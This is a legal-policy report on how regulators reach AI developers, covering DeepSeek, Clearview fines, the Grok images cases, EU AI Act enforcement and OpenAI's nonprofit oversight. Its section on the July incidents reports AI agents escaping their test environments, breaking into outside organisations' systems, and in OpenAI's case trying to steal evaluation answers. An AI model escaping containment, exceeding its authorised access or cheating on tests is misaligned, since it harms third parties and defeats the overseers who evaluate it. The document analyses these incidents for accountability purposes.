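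DeepSeek may have become more willing to deal with regulators, or these requests may have been easier to meet. Adding a warning about invented facts takes little work, whereas keeping Europeans' data out of China could mean rebuilding the service. The Italian results are also hard to reconcile, because one authority had forbidden DeepSeek to process Italians' data, and fifteen months later another was settling how it should warn its Italian users.

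### Fines that nobody collects

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. It has no office in Europe, so each authority there could act alone. Five of them fined the company, which never cooperated.

| Authority | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20m |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.5m |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20m |
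| France | October 2022 | €20m, plus €5.2m in 2023 for ignoring the order that came with the fine |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5m |

The four EU authorities have imposed penalties totalling almost €96 million, and Clearview is not publicly known to have paid any of it. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who might have to answer it if they travelled to Europe.

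Clearview challenged the British fine, and in October 2023 a first tribunal agreed that the ICO lacked jurisdiction. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal found Clearview's work to be within the law's territorial reach but outside its subject matter, because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities British data protection law does not regulate.

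The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reversed that ruling. The tribunal held that selling to foreign governments does not exempt a private company from the law, and that Clearview's processing was connected with monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. But it sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand (RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026)). Clearview then got permission to go to the Court of Appeal (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)). The appeal was still pending in March 2026, almost four years after the fine (Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026)).

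A chatbot developer would find it harder to dispute jurisdiction, because it offers its product directly to people in the UK. The ruling on monitoring matters more for a company that collects British people's data but sells them nothing.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has had similar trouble collecting fines under the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful internet content. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, reports 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise it has to find the company's owners and property abroad and rely on a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Some providers deliberately incorporate in places where the company register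 requires little information.

Ofcom can ask a court to block a service that keeps breaking the law, but not one that has only failed to pay a fine. Griffiths suggests changing this, and expects large firms to be more likely to pay because they usually have British assets. OpenAI and Anthropic have paying customers and staff in London, so a regulator could put far more pressure on them than on Clearview. But the assets must belong to the company that owes the fine, so if the ICO fined OpenAI's San Francisco company, it could not automatically use the property of a separate London subsidiary to collect the money.

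### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The table lists the main authorities that responded. In the table, XIUC is X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that runs X in Europe, and X.AI LLC is the American company that offered the separate Grok app.

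| Authority | Opened | Legal basis | Entity or service | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January 2026 | Online Safety Act | XIUC | Open, and narrower since October |
| European Commission | January 2026 | DSA | XIUC, as provider of X | Open |
| Paris prosecutors | January 2025, over X's algorithms; extended to Grok's deepfakes in January 2026 | French criminal law | X and its managers | Searched X's Paris office and summoned Elon Musk. No outcome known |
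| ICO | 3 February 2026 | UK data protection law | XIUC and X.AI LLC | Open in October |
| Ireland's DPC | 17 February 2026 | GDPR | XIUC | No outcome announced |
| Spanish prosecutors | February 2026 | Spanish criminal law | X, Meta and TikTok | Government ordered an investigation. No outcome known |
| California Department of Justice | By February 2026 | California law | xAI | No outcome known |
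| Indian government | January 2026 | Platforms' due diligence duties | X | Formal notice demanding action |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | January 2026 | National law | Grok | Blocked access |

Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* and Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* cover the cases outside Europe. Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) covers Spain's case and reports that the Commission had ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

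Ofcom and the ICO investigated the same images but could not pursue the same companies. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) covers only X. Ofcom had also questioned xAI, but on 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The duties Ofcom is enforcing against X apply to "user-to-user" services, such as social networks. Ofcom could therefore act on the sharing of an image on X, but not on the creation of the same image in the Grok app.

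The ICO did not have this problem, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whichever service alters it. ICO (2026) names both XIUC and X.AI LLC. In the EU, the DPC's inquiry covers only XIUC, the Irish company. If X.AI LLC has no EU establishment of its own, any national authority could probably investigate the Grok app without waiting for the DPC, as a dozen have done with DeepSeek.

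The Commission may be able to regulate a model through the platform that integrates it. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual risk reports, and none mentions Grok. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X had also rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission accepts Vergnolle's argument, a platform could not avoid its DSA duties for an integrated chatbot by having a sister company run it.

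Prosecutors in the French case have powers that no data protection authority has. They searched X's office in Paris with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. They could do this because X has an office there, even though its European headquarters are in Dublin. They also asked Musk and the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino to attend voluntary interviews in April. IAPP's *France, UK clamp down on X in nonconsensual deepfake probes* notes that anyone who stayed away might later face arrest.

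Nearly eleven months after Ofcom opened its case, none of the European or British authorities in the table had announced a final finding. X restricted the feature in mid-January, while several of the authorities were still preparing to investigate, but the restrictions were incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

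Ofcom's investigation led X to fix one problem immediately, which was that some accounts could see pornography without proving the user's age. Ofcom then set aside the child protection part of the case, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It has not yet issued a provisional notice, which must come before any penalty. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

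Victims can also go to court themselves. The British member of parliament Jess Asato has brought a High Court claim against xAI over sexualised images, and she can do so whether or not Ofcom has jurisdiction over the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, describes the claim as a test of whether a developer is liable for what its users generate.

### Britain outside the one-stop-shop

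The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but it is no longer part of the one-stop-shop. The ICO cannot object to the Irish DPC's draft decisions, and the DPC's decisions do not prevent it from acting. OpenAI's British users fall under its San Francisco company, while Anthropic's fall under its Dublin company. Anthropic's Dublin company could therefore face separate DPC and ICO investigations into the same conduct.

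So far the ICO has mostly used persuasion with both developers. In 2025 it began supervising eleven developers, chosen for their legal risk, UK market share and use of higher-risk training data. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made or promised changes such as clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, when it opened the formal Grok investigation.

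The ICO also thinks that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with British law. It has taken the problem to the government rather than to a tribunal. This may be sensible if the whole industry trains models in the same way, but developers can continue in the meantime. The ICO is also under some pressure to help the industry grow. Ministers asked it for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", and it responded in May (ICO, 2026).

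The ICO has now questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of AI agents, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Poireault (2026) writes in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that the evidence will inform a planned statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

The AI Security Institute knows more about dangerous capabilities than the ICO does, but it has no power to compel anyone. It is a government research body that tests advanced models, often before release, with the developers' agreement. A developer can legally refuse it access, and the institute cannot delay a release or impose a fine. It can only warn the developer and ministers about what it finds.

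As of early December 2026, the government had not introduced an AI bill to change this. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

### Many regulators or one

Developers complain, with some reason, that parallel cases multiply their costs and can produce conflicting orders. In the Grok case, the DPC and the ICO are investigating the same Irish company over the same images under nearly identical laws. They could reach different conclusions, and X might have to pay twice. Having several investigators has not led to a quick decision.

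A second regulator can use a different law to act when the first one doesn't. In 2024, Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, objected to the screens where Google asks users to let its services share their data. The EU's Digital Markets Act covers those screens, but the Commission enforces that law centrally, so the AGCM used consumer law. Google offered to rewrite the screens and reserved the right to use the new version across the European Economic Area. Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* predicts that the Italian case will affect users throughout the EU.

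The AGCM also acted first when Meta barred rival chatbots from WhatsApp. It started proceedings for interim measures in November 2025. The Commission opened its own competition case days later and excluded Italy to avoid an overlap. Authorities can limit duplication by dividing the work, even without a lead authority.

A single enforcer is also an easier target for political pressure. In late 2025 the Commission issued its first penalty under the DSA, fining X €120 million, partly over X's blue checkmarks. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to the fine (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The US government would find it harder to discourage the Commission, Ofcom, the ICO and the Paris prosecutors all at once.

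Whether a local regulator should act or wait for the lead authority depends on what it wants to change. A developer can switch off an image tool or add an age check in one country, so a mistaken local order does limited damage and can be lifted, while waiting for a slow lead authority exposes more people to harm. Training is harder to regulate locally because the same model serves every country. If a dozen authorities set different conditions for using web text, a developer would have to follow the strictest or withdraw from some markets. The case for a single decision on training is therefore strong, provided that the responsible authority makes one.

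## Who enforces the EU AI Act against model developers, and does that reach models still being tested?

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office in Brussels. The enforcer is the same whether a developer has a company in Dublin, in Paris or nowhere in Europe. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the lead authority depends on where a company has its European office.

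The Commission has been able to investigate and fine model developers since 2 August 2026. In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The Commission has questioned both companies and is reportedly preparing formal cases. But the Act excludes testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain whether the Commission can punish anyone for the break-ins.

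### One enforcer for models, several for systems

The Act distinguishes AI models from the AI systems built on them. GPT-6 Astra is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that runs on OpenAI's models. Anyone who provides a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

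National authorities supervise most AI systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) moved supervision of some of them to the AI Office. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office has exclusive authority over a system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on.

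The rule also covers providers in the same corporate group, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. Otherwise, a developer could have provided the model through one subsidiary and the chatbot through another, then argued that a national authority should supervise the chatbot. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

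National authorities supervise several kinds of AI system even when the same developer built both the system and its model. AKOS (Slovenia's communications regulator) and CADE list these exceptions, and the table combines them with the general rules.

| AI system | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude, offered by the group that developed the model | AI Office |
| Grok on X, a very large platform | AI Office |
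| A chatbot that a French retailer builds on Claude | French authority |
| A system covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | National authority |
| Certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III | National authority |
| A system used by police, border authorities or courts | National authority |
| A system used by a financial institution covered by Article 74(6) | National authority |
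| A system used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

If OpenAI sold a research tool to a Spanish court, a Spanish authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model inside it. Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises Grok both on X and in the separate Grok app, whereas in Britain Ofcom could investigate Grok's images on X but not in the app.

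For now, the AI Office's work on systems mostly concerns banned practices and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The main rules for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### What the corporate group still decides

The amended Act, as published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), also covers foreign providers, so a developer cannot change its enforcer the way OpenAI did under the GDPR, by opening an office in the EU. But a developer's corporate structure still determines which company the Commission writes to, and what the Commission can do if that company refuses to pay a fine.

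Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the market. The representative's job is to check that the provider has prepared its technical documents, keep copies for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must give up the role and tell the AI Office why. A provider of an open-source model is exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

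A representative gives the AI Office someone to contact but does not control how the provider trains its models. Article 101 imposes fines on the provider, so the Commission cannot simply collect them from the representative.

Naming an Irish company as the provider, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, removes the need for a representative and makes a fine easier to collect. EU treaty law lets the Commission enforce its fines through member states' courts, and the Irish companies have European offices and customers. A Dublin company would need its parent's help to give the Commission access to a model kept in California, but the parent would have good reason to help if the alternative was a fine on its subsidiary or the loss of the European market.

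The Commission has less leverage over a developer with no known European assets, such as DeepSeek. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web, and the same applies to a Chinese address. But a company can be subject to the law and still not pay its fines, as Clearview AI has shown. The Commission could instead restrict the model's sale in the EU, though this would do little about copies people have already downloaded.

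The choice of provider might also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 refers to the provider's worldwide turnover and does not mention its group. Suppose Larch AI, the hypothetical developer, names a Dublin subsidiary as its provider, and the subsidiary has a turnover of €2 billion while the whole group has a turnover of €40 billion. The maximum fine would be €60 million based on the subsidiary's turnover or €1.2 billion based on the group's. The Commission would probably argue for the larger figure, because EU competition law usually treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one business. No AI Act fine has tested this yet.

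It is also unclear which legal entities have signed the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and reports that Meta has not signed. These are trade names, which the Commission also used when it first published its list, so they do not show whether OpenAI's Irish or American company signed. Soares writes that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the signatory was xAI, the developer of Grok.

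### From a request for information to a ban

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are discussions with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. It held these throughout the year before its powers took effect. The Office promises in the European Commission's online answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, to continue them and to use its formal powers if they are not enough.

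Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a provider. If the provider does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices").

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. A formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can trigger an evaluation. The Office can use its own staff or appoint outside experts.

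The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, makes this power unusually broad. The Commission can demand any access that the provider's own employees have, and more, which can include access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour) and the computers on which it runs. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so the provider could not easily study the tests and prepare its model for them.

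Before August, such access was voluntary. The Next Web reports that the EU asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to provide it. During that wait, a Commission spokesperson told journalists that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP).

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If a provider offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to competition cases in which companies avoid a formal finding against them by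 promising to change their behaviour.

An evaluation could take a long time, so the Commission has also given itself a faster option. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market, before it opens a case. It needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the Act as passed in 2024 has no article on interim measures against models, and the Commission introduced them in a procedural regulation.

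Even the strongest of these measures applies only to the EU market. The Commission could keep a Larch AI model away from European customers, but it could not stop Larch from training the model in San Francisco or selling it in Texas.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, a finding that Luxembourg's authority did not make in its case against Amazon. The same maximum applies to providers that refuse to give information or access. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for those refusals, but the 1% limit comes from Article 99, which covers penalties that national authorities impose.

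Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings and may ask to see the file. If fined, the provider can appeal to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if it is a continuing one, and its investigative steps interrupt that period. The Act sets no earlier deadline for finishing a case.

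The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how quickly it is likely to enforce the AI Act. The largest platforms' duties began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but it took more than two years from the start of those duties to issue its first fine, which was also against X. That is quicker than most of Ireland's major data protection cases, but a frontier developer can release several generations of models in two years.

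### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Christoph argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR cases across 27 countries. Central enforcement does remove disputes about which authority is competent and the wait for other authorities' objections. However, most of the delay in Ireland arose inside the lead authority, before it circulated a draft decision. The AI Office could develop similar internal delays, and no other authority could take over its cases against model providers.

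A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The research group Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. The compliance and safety teams together had 72 people, and would have 110 if they received all the new posts. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wants them to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

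Ireland's DPC has about twice as many staff as the AI Office, and its largest cases still took years. The comparison is rough because the DPC handles thousands of complaints from individuals, while the AI Office oversees far fewer providers. But the 2026 amendments also made the Office responsible for supervising chatbots and platform systems, and its staff must understand models that change every few months.

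Outside experts can fill some of the gap. When appointing them, the Commission must consider whether they had a contract with the developer under evaluation, or with another provider, in at least the previous twelve months. Many people who know how to test frontier models work for the developers or sell services to them, so this could rule out some of the best candidates.

In an open letter, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that without enough evaluators, the AI Office has to rely on what developers tell it. They urge EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about matters such as their computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

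### The July incidents

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, the agents were trying to cheat in their own evaluation by stealing the answers. OpenAI called the breach unprecedented. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it had notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents might have accessed.

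Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. Its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic stopped all such tests on 23 July and published its findings at the end of the month, days after OpenAI's disclosure (Fortune (2026)).

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July they were in talks with both companies. The Commission's powers took effect two days later.

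### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm acts as an authorised representative for model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

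Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that week that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not send these questions to some leading developers because it was already in close contact with them.

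The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal questions. It was therefore using its new powers to address ordinary paperwork failures as well as the risks of the most advanced models.

Virkkunen did not name any recipients in August. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) ("EU wants clarity from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI risks"). She had also told the Scientific Panel that the security questions covered whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

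Both companies had already given the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Accounts differ on when it sent its requests to the companies. Faisal gives 14 October, the day Virkkunen gave a speech about the requests in Dublin, but Inside IT reported her confirmation of them on 12 October.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

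On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it might open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would force the Commission to explain why it thinks the Act applies, but would not mean it had found a breach.

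### Does the research exemption apply?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Both companies' models escaped during tests, so either company could argue that the Act did not apply.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny, a website about AI incidents, includes his comments in its account of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

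The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an unnamed official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which operates worldwide and had customers in the EU who were affected by the breach.

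That comparison is a good reason to regulate AI laboratories, but it does not show that the AI Act already regulates them. A company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and an attack on Hugging Face does not supply the model commercially. Harm in Europe does not by itself make a model subject to the rules.

The Commission might instead point to the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect reliable data. Although the agents ended up in the real world, OpenAI and Anthropic did not plan the attacks as such trials.

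A better argument that the Act covers models still being tested rests on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so some duties begin before release. The code of practice goes further by calling for signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, before it goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

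On this view, the Commission would accuse the provider of failing to assess the risk that its model might escape. It would not punish the tests or the attacks themselves. According to Stanciuc, the people who spoke to Bloomberg described the possible cases similarly, as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Scannell's side could reasonably answer that Article 55 can refer to risks from development and still apply only to companies that put a model on the market. A provider would have to consider at release what had gone wrong in development, but it would have no duty under the Act while the model was still in the laboratory. This reading gives every word of the exemption its ordinary meaning. It also means that a provider need not consider the risk of a model escaping during testing until that testing is over.

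Whether the exemption applies may depend on which models were involved, because it covers only testing before release. Bot Mutiny's account of the legal dispute says both incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. But The Next Web describes OpenAI's Sol as the company's flagship, and Faisal lists Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model in Anthropic's incidents. If any of these was already available in the EU, the exemption would probably not protect the tests on it.

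The table applies the two readings to four cases. The Commission has not published a position this detailed, so the last column is an extrapolation from the official's remarks.

| What happens | Scannell's reading | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A model under test stays in its test environment | The Act does not apply | The Commission would not enforce |
| An unreleased model escapes and affects companies in the EU | The Act does not apply | The Act is enforceable |
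| An unreleased model escapes, and the developer later sells it in the EU | The provider must deal with the risk once it releases the model | The Act is enforceable from the escape |
| A model already on sale in the EU escapes during a new test | The exemption probably does not apply | The Act is enforceable |

The Commission's theory may also fit OpenAI better than Anthropic. The official's version requires an effect on the EU market, and in the autumn the Commission was still asking whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. If the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered were all outside Europe and had no European customers, that version would not cover Anthropic's breaches, even if it is correct.

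Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The Commission could cite that notification if OpenAI later argued that the Act did not apply, although companies sometimes report incidents as a precaution.

Even if the Commission is right about the exemption, it may struggle to impose a fine. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine developers, took effect only on 2 August 2026. Both companies' incidents happened before that date, so the companies could argue that a fine would punish them retrospectively. The Commission could avoid this by focusing on failures that continued after Article 101 took effect, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company had not corrected.

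The developers' American companies presumably ran the tests, so an Irish provider might also argue that it is not responsible for an experiment in California. The Commission could answer that a company that has a model developed for it must also deal with the risks of that development. This answer works well for a model that the Irish company sells, but less well for an internal test model that it has never offered to anyone.

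The Commission can keep asking questions about models that are on sale, and demand access to them, without resolving any of this. It could also accept binding commitments on how the companies contain their tests, which would change their practice without a court ruling on the exemption. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California over the same breach, but its case relies on the state's computer crime law and so does not depend on the exemption either.

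The Act is hardest to apply to models that a developer never sells. Its preamble says that the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model that breaks into other organisations' systems no longer meets those conditions. But a preamble can only help to interpret the Act, and if a court followed Scannell's reading, the AI Office would have no power over an unreleased model, however capable.

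## What power does OpenAI's nonprofit control give to attorneys general?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can ask how OpenAI tests its unreleased models without relying on the AI Act or any other AI law, because they supervise the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's for-profit company. They can demand information from the foundation and sue if its directors neglect its mission. But they cannot themselves order OpenAI to withhold a model, and they have no similar role at Anthropic or Google, because no charity controls those companies.

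### Why states supervise charities

If the directors of an ordinary company misuse its money, the shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help may not know they have lost anything, so state law lets the attorney general act for them. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore represents "all of humanity" in this case.

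Delaware has a claim because OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit there in December 2015. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) explained that incorporation alone allowed Attorney General Jennings to challenge OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit business. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision about a family foundation, a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets, but a court will not overturn a valid decision just because it would have decided differently.

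California's claim comes from its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which makes the AG primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The act also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI (2017) filed a charity registration form there under the act, along with its Delaware certificate of incorporation.

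In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) denied breaching a charitable trust but did not address how far the California attorney general's authority extends, or whether California or Delaware law applied. Under the "internal affairs doctrine", the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's relations with its directors. California could therefore protect charitable assets within the state but might have to judge the directors by Delaware law.

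Anyone other than an AG has great difficulty enforcing a charity's purpose. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and sued it in 2024, asked California for "relator" status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. The AG refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), filed in Musk's own case. OpenAI later argued that Musk was trying to "usurp" the two AGs' authority, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*. OpenAI would find it awkward to abandon that argument if one of the AGs sued.

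### How the two states got their agreements

Until October 2025, the nonprofit managed OpenAI's business directly. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end this control and make the nonprofit a minority shareholder that gave money to health, education and science. Delaware Attorney General Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, which she disclosed in a brief in Musk's case (Law360, *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*, 2025).

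The strongest opposition came from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that a former OpenAI employee helped organise. Not For Private Gain (2025) cited *Oberly v. Kirby* to argue that giving up nonprofit control would breach the directors' duty to the public and weaken the attorneys general's ability to protect the public. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation (PBC).

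California's AG, Rob Bonta, and OpenAI's nonprofit signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October. Delaware's AG, Kathy Jennings, announced a "statement of no objection" the next day. Her office had spent more than a year on the review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. The officials involved told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they had helped keep OpenAI true to its mission (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, 2025).

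The table is based on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). "The Foundation" is the nonprofit and "the PBC" is the for-profit company.

| Term | Who can enforce it | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Class N shares give the Foundation the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, and a right to remove them | The Foundation. The AGs can sue the Foundation's directors if they neglect their duties | The Foundation may give up the shares |
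| On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission | The Foundation, by replacing directors. The AGs act through the Foundation | Other decisions, such as prices or lobbying |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation, under a contract with the PBC | The AGs get no power to halt a release themselves |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes | California's AG | The AG gets time to object but no veto |
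| A Foundation committee is available to meet the AG twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter | California's AG | Nobody has to publish what they discuss |
| A San Francisco court hears disputes | California's AG or the Foundation | The PBC is not a party to the memorandum |

The last row matters because so many of the promises concern the PBC. For example, the PBC must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. If it didn't, California would probably have to sue the Foundation for not making its subsidiary comply. A lawyer at OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the companies the Foundation controls, signed on the Foundation's behalf.

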